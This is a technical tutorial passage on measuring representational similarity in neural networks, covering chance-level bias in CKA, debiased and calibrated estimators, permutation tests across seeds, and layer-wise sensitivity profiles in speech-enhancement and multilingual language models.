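PR is the participation ratio, the squared trace of a centered Gram matrix divided by its squared norm. It measures the effective number of directions along which a layer varies. Averaging L over all shuffles gives a matrix with one value everywhere on the diagonal and another everywhere off it. Its rows must still sum to zero, so it equals H · trace(L)/(n − 1), where H is the centering matrix. The numerator of CKA therefore averages trace(K) · trace(L)/(n − 1), and dividing by the norms of K and L gives the formula. A 4,096-unit layer with a participation ratio of 50 has a chance similarity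 of only 0.05 with 1,000 inputs, so computing the chance similarity is better than assuming the isotropic value.

Chance similarity can distort a comparison between layers even when every layer uses the same inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared the layers of two image networks with human brain recordings of the same pictures. CKA rose from layer to layer, even after shuffling paired each picture with the response to another. For magnetic recordings, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Without the shuffled scores, an experimenter would have reported a trend across depth that had nothing to do with the pictures.

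Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines two image encoders for agents that play computer-generated game levels. In one game, the first encoder's raw CKA between two sets of frames was 3.44 times the second's. After dividing each score by that encoder's chance level, the ratio was 1.14.

Width also inflates the score when the two representations really do share something. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider responses of the form x = √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) v and y = √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) w, where u is a shared random signal and v and w are private ones. With unlimited inputs, CKA equals ρ². With a fixed number of inputs, it approaches 1 as the layer widens, whatever the value of ρ. Repeating the calculation above for this case gives

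CKA ≈ (nρ² + d) / (n + d)

At ρ = 0.5, the true value is 0.25, but the score measured with 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs is 0.85. Unrelated layers of the same size score 0.80, so the usable range lies almost entirely between 0.80 and 1. Subtracting this chance level from the score and dividing by 1 minus the chance level recovers ρ² in this model.

### Debiased CKA

The simplest remedy is more probe inputs, since d/(n + d) falls as n grows. If more inputs are not available, the experimenter can use a debiased estimator. Most of the chance agreement comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, where each input meets itself, so the estimator sets both diagonals to zero. Write K̃ and L̃ for the uncentered Gram matrices after this step. The unbiased form of HSIC, which Song and colleagues derived, is

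HSICᵤ = (1 / (n(n − 3))) · (trace(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2))

The first term measures agreement over pairs of different inputs. The other two apply centering without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA replaces HSIC with HSICᵤ in both the numerator and the denominator, and can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had from 10 to 250,000 columns. The formula for unequal widths, √(d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂))), predicts that ordinary CKA climbs from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Ordinary CKA did rise strongly with width, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. On the brain recordings, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data, slightly positive for the correctly paired functional MRI data, and zero for the magnetic recordings.

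Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages zero under shuffling, with a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))) for n inputs, provided both layers have a positive HSICᵤ with themselves. The standard deviation is 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs, regardless of layer width. For the four inputs of the two-unit example it is 0.71, which is too large for the score to be useful. In that example, debiased CKA is 1 for every value of a, although ordinary CKA falls as a shrinks. Debiasing corrects the average score over many samples of inputs, but the score from a small sample can still be badly wrong.

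### When only some units are recorded

A separate bias arises when the experimenter records only some of a layer's units. Neuroscientists can rarely avoid this, and machine-learning researchers sometimes do it to save memory. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA then comes out too low. If the full populations have participation ratios γ₁ and γ₂ and the experimenter records Q₁ and Q₂ units from them, the expected score is about the true CKA times

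1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

Two perfectly aligned populations that vary along 300 directions, with 200 units recorded from each, would score 0.40 instead of 1. Adding probe inputs does not correct this, because the formula does not include the number of inputs. Chun and colleagues found the same effect in monkeys. They split the electrodes in one brain region into two sets, which should match almost perfectly on average, but both the ordinary and the debiased estimator gave scores far below 1.

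Murphy and colleagues concluded from their random matrices that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that this is true only when the real similarity is zero, because the factor above then multiplies zero. Their estimator also removes the terms in which a recorded unit is paired with itself, and it recovered the right value in synthetic and monkey data.

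The factor is valid only if each representation has its own independent sample of units. When experimenters compare one network under two inputs, they usually record the same subset of units both times, and Chun and colleagues note that this biases the numerator as well as the denominator. Recording every unit of the layer avoids the problem. If memory is limited, it is better to keep all units and accumulate XᵀY over batches of inputs than to drop units.

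### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing requires a new derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any of them:

1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each response in X is paired with the response to a random input, and compute the score again. Do this K times; they use K = 200.
3. Sort the 201 scores, including the observed one, and take the value at the 95% position as the threshold τ. With 201 scores this is the 191st.
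4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

They also report a p-value, (1 + n) / (K + 1), where n is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s and K is the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/201.

Step 4 applies the same rescaling that recovered ρ² above, but uses the threshold τ instead of the average chance level. In the earlier example with 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, τ is just above 0.80, so a raw score of 0.85 becomes about 0.25 and one of 0.80 becomes zero. In simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, calibrated scores of unrelated data stayed at zero, and the false-alarm rate did not exceed 5%.

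The guarantee requires the rows to be exchangeable, meaning that if there were no relation, every pairing would be equally likely. Frames from one video or sentences from one document violate this condition. For such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, such as shuffling only within blocks of related inputs or shuffling whole blocks.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Two 128-layer models have 16,384 pairs. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, scoring every layer pair, and keeping the maximum. The observed maximum must then exceed the 95th percentile of these shuffled maxima. In their simulations,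 calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum still left scores inflated.

They applied the method to the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 in their setup, and does not depend on width. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but found little evidence that the models converge on overall layout.

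### How calibration can change a trend

Shi and colleagues accept that chance similarity exists but dispute what happened to the trend. The threshold for a layer maximum depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance similarity, which are those with the largest participation ratios, but the best real match may be in a different pair. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 at its best pair and has a highest chance level of 0.20, while a larger model scores 0.60 and has a highest chance level of 0.45. Calibration lowers the scores to 0.38 and 0.27, which reverses their order even if the larger model's best pair had a chance level near zero.

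They checked this on four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between model size and the best CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the largest chance level, as the analysis requires. Calibration preserved the trend only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. The trend in debiased CKA changed by at most 0.06 in any family. When the layer was fixed in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign throughout.

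LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to reach significance. Shi and colleagues expected Pythia to lose its trend too, but it didn't. Contrary to their prediction, calibrating each pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend on LLaMA-1. Normalizing the activations differently was enough to change a BLOOMZ trend from 0.70 to −1.00, even though no maximum was taken. Their results leave open whether large models converge in overall layout, and they give good reason to distrust any single calibrated maximum.

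This dispute mostly doesn't apply when a network is compared with itself, because each layer has an obvious counterpart and there is no need to search for one. Debiased CKA between corresponding layers has a chance level of zero at every depth when all units are recorded.

### Why "better than chance" is rarely the question

The shuffle test can reject only the hypothesis that two representations are unrelated. In a self-comparison, that hypothesis is almost always false, because the network receives the same inputs in both conditions and has either the same weights or the same architecture and mostly the same training. Nearly every layer, whether the factor has transformed it or left it unchanged, will therefore reach the smallest possible p-value.

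A score can also pass the test for reasons unrelated to the changed factor. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* examines CKA scores comparing one encoder's representations of 1,024 frames from the agent's training levels with its representations of 1,024 frames from new levels. The scores were 13 to 86 standard deviations above the shuffled average, but they were the same when further training frames from the same time steps replaced the frames from new levels. Shuffling one side sharply lowered both sets of scores, in one game by a factor of about six. The scores had been high because the paired frames came from the same points in play. CKA requires row i of both matrices to come from the same input, and in this comparison it never did.

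The experimenter wants to know whether two conditions differ more than two replicates of one condition do. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) therefore shows the CKA between networks trained on the same task with different seeds next to the CKA between networks trained on different tasks. Some same-task scores varied considerably, so without them a reader might have mistaken differences that the seed alone can produce for effects of the task.

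### Measuring the effect

Let W₁ be the average similarity between replicates of the first condition, W₂ the same for the second, and B the average similarity between a network from one condition and a network from the other. The effect of the factor on a layer is

E = (W₁ + W₂)/2 − B

A between-condition score of 0.80 gives an effect of 0.10 if replicates score 0.92 and 0.88 (mean 0.90), but no effect if they score 0.82 and 0.78 (mean 0.80).

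For CKA, this difference has a simple geometric meaning. Center each network's Gram matrix and scale it to norm 1, so that the CKA of two networks is the dot product of their tables. Let M₁ and M₂ be the average tables of the two conditions over all possible replicates. Because replicates vary independently, W₁ averages ‖M₁‖², W₂ averages ‖M₂‖², and B averages the dot product of M₁ and M₂. Substituting these gives

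E = ½ ‖M₁ − M₂‖²

So the true effect is never negative, and it is zero only when the two average tables are identical. An estimate from a few networks can still fall slightly below zero. The definition also splits the total departure from perfect similarity into two parts:

1 − B = ½(1 − W₁) + ½(1 − W₂) + E

The first two terms on the right are variation between replicates, and the last is the effect of the factor.

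E can be positive even when the factor has not moved the layer in a new direction. Averaging replicates that differ from one another shrinks the mean table, so if the second condition only makes training more erratic, M₂ is a scaled-down version of M₁ and E is still positive. Experimenters therefore need replicates in every condition and can't reuse the reference's W₁ for the others.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, show how much replicate similarity can depend on the condition. They trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For a two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. When signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.80 with five training examples per input dimension, 0.09 with 1.1, and 0.17 with 0.5.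 It is lowest when the network has just enough capacity to fit every training example exactly. They found the same dip in nonlinear networks and with real image data, using a neighbor-based measure. If an experiment cut the training data from 5 examples per dimension to 1.1, similarity between conditions would be very low, even though every network was learning the same rule.

The ratio B/√(W₁W₂), which is the cosine of the angle between M₁ and M₂, can separate the two cases. It stays at 1 when the factor has only added variability. But a rise in this ratio, or a fall in E, does not show that the conditions have become more alike. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), researchers trained models of different people's brain activity with an increasingly strong incentive to make the representations similar. Measured similarity fell from 0.153 to 0.135. Its ceiling, the highest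 score that the variation in the data allows, fell by 0.074, so the gap between the two shrank by 0.057. Reporting W₁, W₂ and B separately prevents readers from mistaking a change like this for greater similarity.

### Testing the condition labels

To test whether E could be due to chance, an experimenter can shuffle the condition labels of the trained networks while keeping the probe inputs paired. Ecologists have long used such tests to compare the species found at different sites. Anderson (2001) describes the common design, which is to choose a distance between observations, compare distances within groups with distances between groups, and permute the observations to see how often chance produces as large a contrast.

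Analysis of similarities, or ANOSIM, is a ready-made version. It uses the ranks of the distances, so it works with any similarity measure. For N networks, compute the dissimilarity of all M = N(N − 1)/2 pairs, for instance as 1 − CKA, and rank them from the most similar pair to the least. With r_B the average rank of the pairs between conditions and r_W that of the pairs within conditions, the statistic is

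R = (r_B − r_W) / (M/2)

R is near 0 when the labels make no difference and 1 when every pair between conditions is more dissimilar than every pair within one. With five seeds in each of two conditions, the ten networks form M = 45 pairs, 20 within conditions and 25 between them. In the clearest possible result, the within-condition pairs hold ranks 1 to 20, which average 10.5, and the between-condition pairs hold ranks 21 to 45, which average 33. The difference is 22.5, or M/2, so R = 1.

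The p-value is the fraction of all possible labelings, including the true one, whose R is at least as high as the observed R. Ten networks can be labeled as two groups of five in 252 ways, but swapping the group names doesn't change R, so only 126 splits are distinct. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008. With three seeds per condition there are only 10 splits, so p cannot fall below 0.10. PRIMER-e, which publishes statistical software for ecologists, advises against this level of replication because a test at the 5% level would have no power.

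| Seeds per condition | Distinct splits | Smallest p | Smallest p, matched seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The last column applies when both conditions use the same seeds and the experimenter wants to account for possible similarity between networks that share a seed. The experimenter can then swap labels only within a seed, which gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ distinct labelings for k seeds, so a 5% test needs at least six matched seeds. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), which compares networks trained on the same tasks in a different order, also keeps each seed's two networks together and resamples whole seeds to estimate uncertainty.

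The 45 similarity scores aren't independent, because each network appears in nine of them. A single run that trained badly would lower four within-condition scores and five between-condition scores at once. An ordinary t-test that treats the scores as 45 observations is therefore invalid. The experiment has ten independent observations, one for each trained network. More probe inputs make each score more precise, but neither more inputs nor more layers increase the number of observations.

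Like E, these tests can respond to a difference in variability alone. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) used PERMANOVA, a relative of ANOSIM that works with the distances themselves, to test whether a model's activations separate texts about different symptoms. The study also ran a permutation test on the spread within each group and kept only layers where that test found no significant difference. This is a reasonable filter with hundreds of texts, but with five networks per condition the spread test would detect only very large differences, so comparing W₁ with W₂ directly is more informative.

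### Testing many layers at once

An experimenter who tests 24 layers and reports the one with the lowest p-value faces the same selection problem as one who searches for the best layer pair. The usual correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With five seeds per condition, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/126 to 24/126, or 0.19, so no layer could reach significance.

The maximum method that Gröger and colleagues use for shuffled inputs also works for shuffled labels. Each of the 126 labelings assigns the same labels at every layer and gives one R per layer, of which only the highest is kept. A layer's corrected p-value is the fraction of labelings whose highest R is at least as large as that layer's observed R. Because activity in neighboring layers is correlated, the maxima rise much less than they would for 24 independent tests, and a p-value of 1/126 is still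 possible. But if another labeling reaches R = 1 at any of the 24 layers, the tie raises the lowest possible corrected p-value to 2/126.

Choosing the layers before seeing the results makes the correction unnecessary. In the study of training order, the main score was defined in advance as 1 minus the average CKA of two named layers.

To support the claim that layer 20 changed more than layer 5, the experimenter has to test the difference between the two layers' effects, again by relabeling or resampling whole networks. Finding a significant effect at layer 20 but not at layer 5 is not enough.

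### Replicates when the weights are fixed

If only the input changes, there is no second training run, and the network usually computes its activations deterministically. Rerunning the same inputs then gives the same matrix, so the replicate similarity is exactly 1, and any drop would count as an effect against that baseline. The choice of a better replicate depends on the claim.

When the factor has a random component, a replicate is a new draw of that component. To study noise at a given loudness, the experimenter can mix the same clean recordings with different stretches of noise at that loudness and compare the resulting activations with each other. Suppose two of these noisy versions have a similarity of 0.90 with each other, and each has a similarity of 0.92 with the clean recordings. The clean condition has no randomness, so its replicate similarity is 1, and E = (1 + 0.90)/2 − 0.92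 = 0.03. Similarity to the clean recordings has dropped by 0.08 from 1. The particular stretch of noise accounts for 0.05 of that drop, and a shift common to all noise of that loudness accounts for the other 0.03. Each draw takes one pass through the network, so the experimenter can make dozens, and the small-sample limits in the table above no longer matter.

Some factors have no random component, such as translating a prompt into French, which gives the same text each time. In these cases, a useful substitute for a replicate is a change of similar size that should not matter for the research question, such as a paraphrase in the original language. Researchers can then compare the between-condition score with the score for paraphrases, but the quality of the result depends on how well they choose the paraphrases.

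New draws of noise don't show whether the result would hold for other inputs. To test that, the experimenter divides the inputs into independent groups, computes the similarity between conditions within each group, and examines how much it varies across groups. Within each group, the two conditions must contain the same inputs in the same order, since computing CKA between different inputs would repeat the mistake of the game-level comparison. Each group should also be a unit that was sampled independently. For speech, this is the speaker, because recordings of one voice resemble each other. The groups should be equal in size or the scores debiased, because the chance level depends on group size.

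These replicates all use the same network. Testing a thousand speakers with a hundred draws of noise can show that a given layer of one trained model responds strongly to noise. To show that this kind of model generally responds that way, researchers need several models trained from different seeds. They need an untrained network as a control to show that training is responsible.

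## Changing the input while the weights stay fixed

With fixed weights, any difference between a layer's two sets of activations comes from the input. The experimenter can apply the change in many small steps, which shows how quickly each layer's representation changes as well as how much.

### From one score to a slope

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a factor with measurable levels, such as the loudness of noise, and a reference level, usually the unaltered input.
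2. Make an altered version of every probe input at every level, and keep each version paired with its original. Two sets of unrelated prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, offer no such pairing.
3. Run all versions through the network and record every layer.
4. At each level, compute each layer's similarity to the reference.
5. Fit a straight line to each layer's scores: CKA(s) = α + βs.

Here s is the level of the factor, β is the sensitivity slope, and α is the fitted similarity at s = 0. If a layer's similarity is 0.40 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, 0.60 at 10 and 0.80 at 20, then α is 0.40 and β is 0.02 per decibel.

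At 0 decibels the noise carries as much energy as the voice, so α measures how robust a layer's representation is under a fixed, adverse condition. This interpretation depends on where the scale's zero is. If the factor is the percentage of misspelled words, zero means clean text, where every layer scores 1, so α doesn't measure robustness. In that case, the experimenter should move the zero to a level at which the network performs poorly.

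Fitting a straight line can also hide the shape of a curve. Suppose one layer's similarity rises steadily from 0.5 at −10 decibels to 1 at 30 decibels. Another layer's similarity rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 between −10 and 10 decibels, then stays at 1 up to 30. Both layers have a fitted slope of 0.0125 per decibel, although the second layer's similarity changes twice as fast while it is rising. The line explains all of the variation in the first curve but only about 80% in the second. This share, known as R², should be reported with every slope.

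### Noise in a speech-enhancement network

Amar and colleagues' study of MUSE is the fullest example of this design. MUSE has an encoder that progressively lowers a recording's resolution and a decoder that restores it. The 24 probed layers form six blocks of four: two encoder blocks, one latent block in the middle, two decoder blocks and a refinement block. They mixed each of the 824 clean recordings with 18 recordings of background noise at 41 noise levels, which gave 14,832 mixtures per level. They computed CKA separately for each mixture and averaged the scores at each level.

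The straight line fitted well, with an R² of at least 0.96 at every layer. The intercept α fell from 0.99 at the first encoder layer to 0.25 at the first refinement layer. At the layer with the steepest slope, 0.0226 per decibel, ten decibels of extra noise lowered similarity by more than 0.2.

Within each encoder block, the slopes grew from layer to layer, then dropped back at the start of the next block. In each decoder block, the first layer, where a skip connection brings encoder activity back in, had the steepest slope, and later layers were progressively less sensitive.

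It may seem odd that a network built to remove noise should differ most between clean and noisy input in its late layers, where one might expect the noise to be gone. Amar and colleagues offer an explanation from classical signal processing. The Wiener filter, a standard method of noise removal, multiplies each frequency at each moment by a gain

G = ξ / (1 + ξ)

where ξ is the ratio of speech energy to noise energy at that point. With nearly clean input, ξ is large and the gain stays close to 1. With heavy noise, the gain is near 0 and changes quickly with ξ. A good noise remover therefore has to treat clean and noisy input differently, and the late layers of MUSE may be where it does so. This is an interpretation, since Amar and colleagues did not alter those layers to see whether the noise removal suffered.

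### Channels as rows

Amar and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over time to get the matrices described earlier, one per recording, with channels as rows and frequencies as columns. An entry of the Gram matrix is large when two channels have similar frequency profiles relative to the average channel. CKA measures whether channels that are similar for the clean recording are also similar for the noisy one.

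This layout requires units to correspond between the representations being compared, which fixed weights guarantee. It gives each recording its own score, so the experimenter can average scores over any subset of recordings or noises and resample the recordings to estimate uncertainty.

The layout also changes which differences affect the CKA score. In the usual layout, with inputs as rows, reordering the channels has no effect. Here it lowers the score, while reordering the frequencies in the same way for all channels has no effect. Each score covers a single recording, so it can't show whether different recordings still produce distinguishable activations in the layer.

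A high score can even occur when the activations have changed a great deal. Suppose each channel simply multiplies the spectrum of the input by its own fixed weight, so that the entry for channel c and frequency f is w_c · z_f. After centering, the Gram matrix is

K = ‖z‖² (w − w̄)(w − w̄)ᵀ

where w̄ is the average weight. The spectrum z enters only through its total size, which CKA ignores, so the score is 1 for any two spectra, however different. An α of 0.99 at the first encoder layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer filters out noise. The layer may be passing the noise along in a way that leaves the relations among its channels unchanged. A direct distance between the clean and noisy activations would distinguish these cases.

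The number of rows now equals the number of channels, which experimenters cannot increase, so chance similarity could distort the profile. To check this, Amar and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with debiased CKA on 150 recordings, nine noise levels and two noises, without the averaging over time. The slopes correlated at 0.98 with those from ordinary CKA, and the same layer had the steepest slope.

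### Noise types, reverberation and other networks

MUSE's training data included eight of the 18 noises. Amar and colleagues fitted the profile separately for those eight and for the five noises in the standard test set, which were new to the network. The slopes of the 24 layers correlated at 0.98 between the two groups, and the first layer of the first decoder block had the steepest slope in both. The average slope was slightly higher for the test noises (0.0145) than for the training noises (0.0136). Novelty doesn't explain the difference, because the remaining five noises were also new to the network and had an average slope of 0.0135.

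Reverberation damages speech differently, by overlapping the voice with delayed copies of itself. The researchers took 88 measured room responses from six types of room and split each into early reflections, up to 50 milliseconds, and a late tail. They then rescaled the tail to set the ratio of early to late energy at 13 levels from −5 to 25 decibels. The reference was the same voice in the same room with the tail almost removed, so early reflections were present in both conditions and could not count as a change.

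MUSE had learned to remove noise but not reverberation, so Amar and colleagues first trained it further on reverberant speech. The noise and reverberation profiles therefore come from networks with different weights. Across the 24 layers, the two sets of slopes still had a rank correlation of 0.84, and the intercepts 0.86, but the steepest slope moved from a decoder layer that receives a skip connection to an encoder layer that feeds one. To see how much the extra training mattered, the researchers also ran reverberant speech through the original network, and its slopes correlated at 0.91 with those of the retrained network.

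The most informative control used three untrained versions of MUSE with random weights. Their average CKA never fell below 0.98 at any layer or noise level, and their largest slope was 0.00105 per decibel, about 1/21 of the steepest slope in the trained network. In two of the three versions, the slopes also tended to grow with depth, so that trend can appear without training. Only the trained network had large slopes and peaks at the skip connections.

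These scores near 1 don't show that random weights cancel noise, because a layer that only rescales the input spectrum scores 1 as well.

Slopes also grew with depth in one of two other noise-removal networks. MP-SENet works on sound spectra, as MUSE does, and its slopes grew with depth (rank correlation 0.83 over eight layers). Demucs works directly on the sound wave, and its slopes shrank with depth (rank correlation −0.73 over 11 layers). Its most robust layer was the bottleneck between encoder and decoder, a recurrent layer that carries information forward in time. The bottleneck had an α of 0.82 at 0 decibels of noise and 0.90 under reverberation, while the next best layer had 0.74 in each case.

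Sensitivity therefore varies with depth in all three networks, but the late layers are not always the most sensitive, even among networks that do the same job. Part of the difference between networks could come from the measurement. For Demucs, the rows were moments in time and the columns were channels, and Amar and colleagues caution that profiles are comparable only when the rows have the same meaning.

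### What the ceiling at 1 does to the two numbers

In all six combinations of network and damage, layers with a high intercept had a low slope. Much of this apparent tradeoff between robustness and sensitivity is arithmetic, because CKA cannot exceed 1 and nearly every layer comes close to that ceiling at the mildest level of damage. If every layer reached 0.98 at 30 decibels along a straight line, its intercept would determine its slope. A layer with an α of 0.98 would have a slope of 0, and one with an α of 0.25 would have a slope of 0.73/30, or about 0.024.

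Amar and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let c be a layer's similarity at the mildest level, s_max. For a perfectly straight curve, β = (c − α)/s_max. Write r_c for the correlation between α and c across layers, and define the saturation spread as

f = sd(c) / sd(α)

where sd is the standard deviation across layers. The covariance of α with c − α is r_c · sd(c) · sd(α) − sd(α)². Dividing by the standard deviations of α and of c − α gives

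r(α, β) = (r_c f − 1) / √(f² − 2r_c f + 1)

As f approaches 0, meaning that all layers end at the same height, the correlation approaches −1 whatever the network does. The correlation can be positive only if r_c f exceeds 1, which requires f to exceed 1. For any f below 1, the correlation is negative, with a magnitude of at least √(1 − f²).

| Network | Factor | Correlation of α and β | Saturation spread f |
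|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | noise | −0.950 | 0.275 |
| MUSE | reverberation | −0.993 | 0.037 |
| MP-SENet | noise | −0.988 | 0.137 |
| MP-SENet | reverberation | −0.999 | 0.025 |
| Demucs | noise | −0.877 | 0.956 |
| Demucs | reverberation | −0.918 | 0.167 |

For MUSE under noise, the formula requires a correlation with a magnitude of at least 0.96. The measured value falls just short of that because the real curves bend a little. Demucs under noise is the only case where the formula allows a wide range of correlations. The minimum there is 0.29 and the measured value is 0.877, so the network itself contributes something to the relation.

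The ceiling does not determine which layers have steep slopes, so the depth profile remains a finding. But in MUSE the slope and the intercept are nearly the same measurement, so reporting them as two independent results counts the same evidence twice. The same caution applies to any study that tracks similarity to a clean reference over a range of damage.

### Recordings are not speakers

Amar and colleagues also examined whether MUSE improves speech more when a layer is more similar to the clean reference. They measured the improvement in each recording with standard quality scores. Noise level affects both similarity and improvement, so they subtracted the average of each at every noise level and correlated what remained.

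At the last layer of the first decoder block, the 95% interval for this correlation was 0.041 wide when the researchers resampled recordings. When they resampled speakers, it was 0.505 wide and included zero. The speaker is the independently sampled unit here, and the standard test set has only two. The researchers added two more from the training data, but four speakers were still too few to support a claim about speakers in general.

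The choice changed one of their conclusions. For PESQ, a score that predicts how listeners judge speech quality, the recordings taken together seemed to show a clear negative correlation in the decoder, but when each speaker was analyzed separately, the sign of the correlation differed between speakers. The result for another score, which measures how closely the output matches the clean waveform, was more consistent, with a positive correlation for all four speakers at all 24 layers.

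The wide interval is for the correlation with quality, not the slopes. But the published intervals for the slopes come from resampling noises and recordings from the two test speakers. They show that the profile is stable for those two voices, but don't measure how much it would vary across others.

### The same sentence in another language

Some factors, such as the language a sentence is written in, have no intermediate levels, so there is no slope to fit, but the comparison across depth works as before. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, 2025) ran translated sentence pairs from novels through DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. One sentence of each pair was in English and the other in Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian, with 1,000 to 3,000 pairs per language.

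Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens in the same order, so Acevedo and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens to get one row per sentence. They left out the last two tokens, which were always punctuation and would have made the sentences look alike for a trivial reason.

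Their measure, the Information Imbalance, is related to the nearest-neighbor scores. It takes each sentence's nearest neighbor in X and finds how that neighbor ranks by distance in Y. The average rank, multiplied by 2/(N − 1) for N sentences, is close to 0 if neighbors in X are also neighbors in Y and close to 1 if the two are unrelated. The measure is directional, so it can show that X predicts Y better than Y predicts X.

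For every language, the imbalance was lowest in a group of central layers, where the representations of a sentence and its translation were most alike. It was higher at both ends of the network, and higher at the first layer than at the last. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the sentence pairs, the imbalance rose to 1 at every layer, so the similarity came from shared meaning and not from general properties of the two languages. Representations of English sentences tended to predict those of their translations better than the reverse. CKA gave qualitatively the same results.

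Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, found a similar pattern in multilingual BERT, a much smaller and older model with 12 layers, trained on 104 languages. After they trained it further to analyze grammar, the CKA similarity between its representations of English sentences and their Russian translations rose across the layers to 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined.

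In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a reason for the peak in the middle. They built artificial languages in which a tree of rules generates every sentence. Two languages share the rules near the top of the tree, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and vocabulary near the bottom. To predict the next word as well as possible, a model has to work upward from the words to the shared symbols and then back down to the words of one language, so the shared symbols are most prominent halfway through the model. Small Transformers they trained on these languages had the predicted profile.

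Doshi and colleagues also varied the distance between the artificial languages in steps. The languages had four levels of rules, of which one, two or three were specific to each language. Similarity in the middle layers fell as more levels became language-specific. Each setting needed newly trained models, so the factor varied in the training data as well as in the input. The theory's central assumption is that natural languages share their upper levels in this way, and the match between the profiles supports it only indirectly.

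In a second experiment in the same study, Doshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a shared symbol from a layer's response to one language, then tested it on the other. When the model's training data contained no sentences that mixed the two languages, the classifier largely failed, even though the neighbors matched well. Training the model on more data of this kind did not fix the problem. The two languages had similar layouts but used different directions in the layer. CKA and the Information Imbalance both ignore rotation, so neither can detect this difference, even when they indicate high similarity.

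Because the weights are fixed, the experimenter can also compare the representations of a sentence and its translation directly, for instance by cosine, but this comparison needs its own baseline. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports high cosines between Finnish sentences and their English translations in the middle layers, but the cosines between Finnish sentences and random English ones followed the same pattern. The model's representations were all concentrated in a small region. A high cosine for true translations is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the cosine for mismatched pairs.

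A layer's activations also include much that earlier layers computed, because a Transformer's skip connections carry it forward. To isolate what each layer adds, Doshi and colleagues used linear regression to predict its activations from the previous layer's and kept only the remainder. In most layers of two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the remainders were more alike across languages than the full activations were. This correction would be useful in other studies of changed inputs, where differences carried forward from early layers can obscure what a later layer does.

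### When the change breaks the pairing of rows

Experimenters can also vary text along a scale by changing how much of it they corrupt. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 300 passages in six ways at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. They used CKA to compare how the layers of GPT-2, an early language model, responded to the corrupted and clean passages. Similarity generally fell as the corruption rate rose. Random characters and typing errors lowered similarity most, while shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text lowered it comparatively little.

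This ranking is hard to interpret because the matrices had one row per token. A typo can split a word into several unusual tokens, which shifts every later token. Row 60 of the clean matrix and row 60 of the corrupted one may then belong to different words. Cutting both passages to 128 tokens makes the matrices the same size but doesn't realign the rows. Chan and colleagues state that four of their six corruptions have this problem, including random characters and typos, the two that lowered CKA most.

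Replacing tokens one for one avoids the problem, since every position stays in place. Chan and colleagues used an attack algorithm to choose replacement tokens that made the passage as hard as possible for the model to predict, and compared them with random tokens in the same positions. At a replacement rate of 30%, the chosen tokens lowered CKA in GPT-2 more than the random ones did. Because both versions changed the same positions, the difference came from which tokens the algorithm picked. For typos, one could average over the tokens of each sentence, as the translation studies do, but this would lose detail about individual words.

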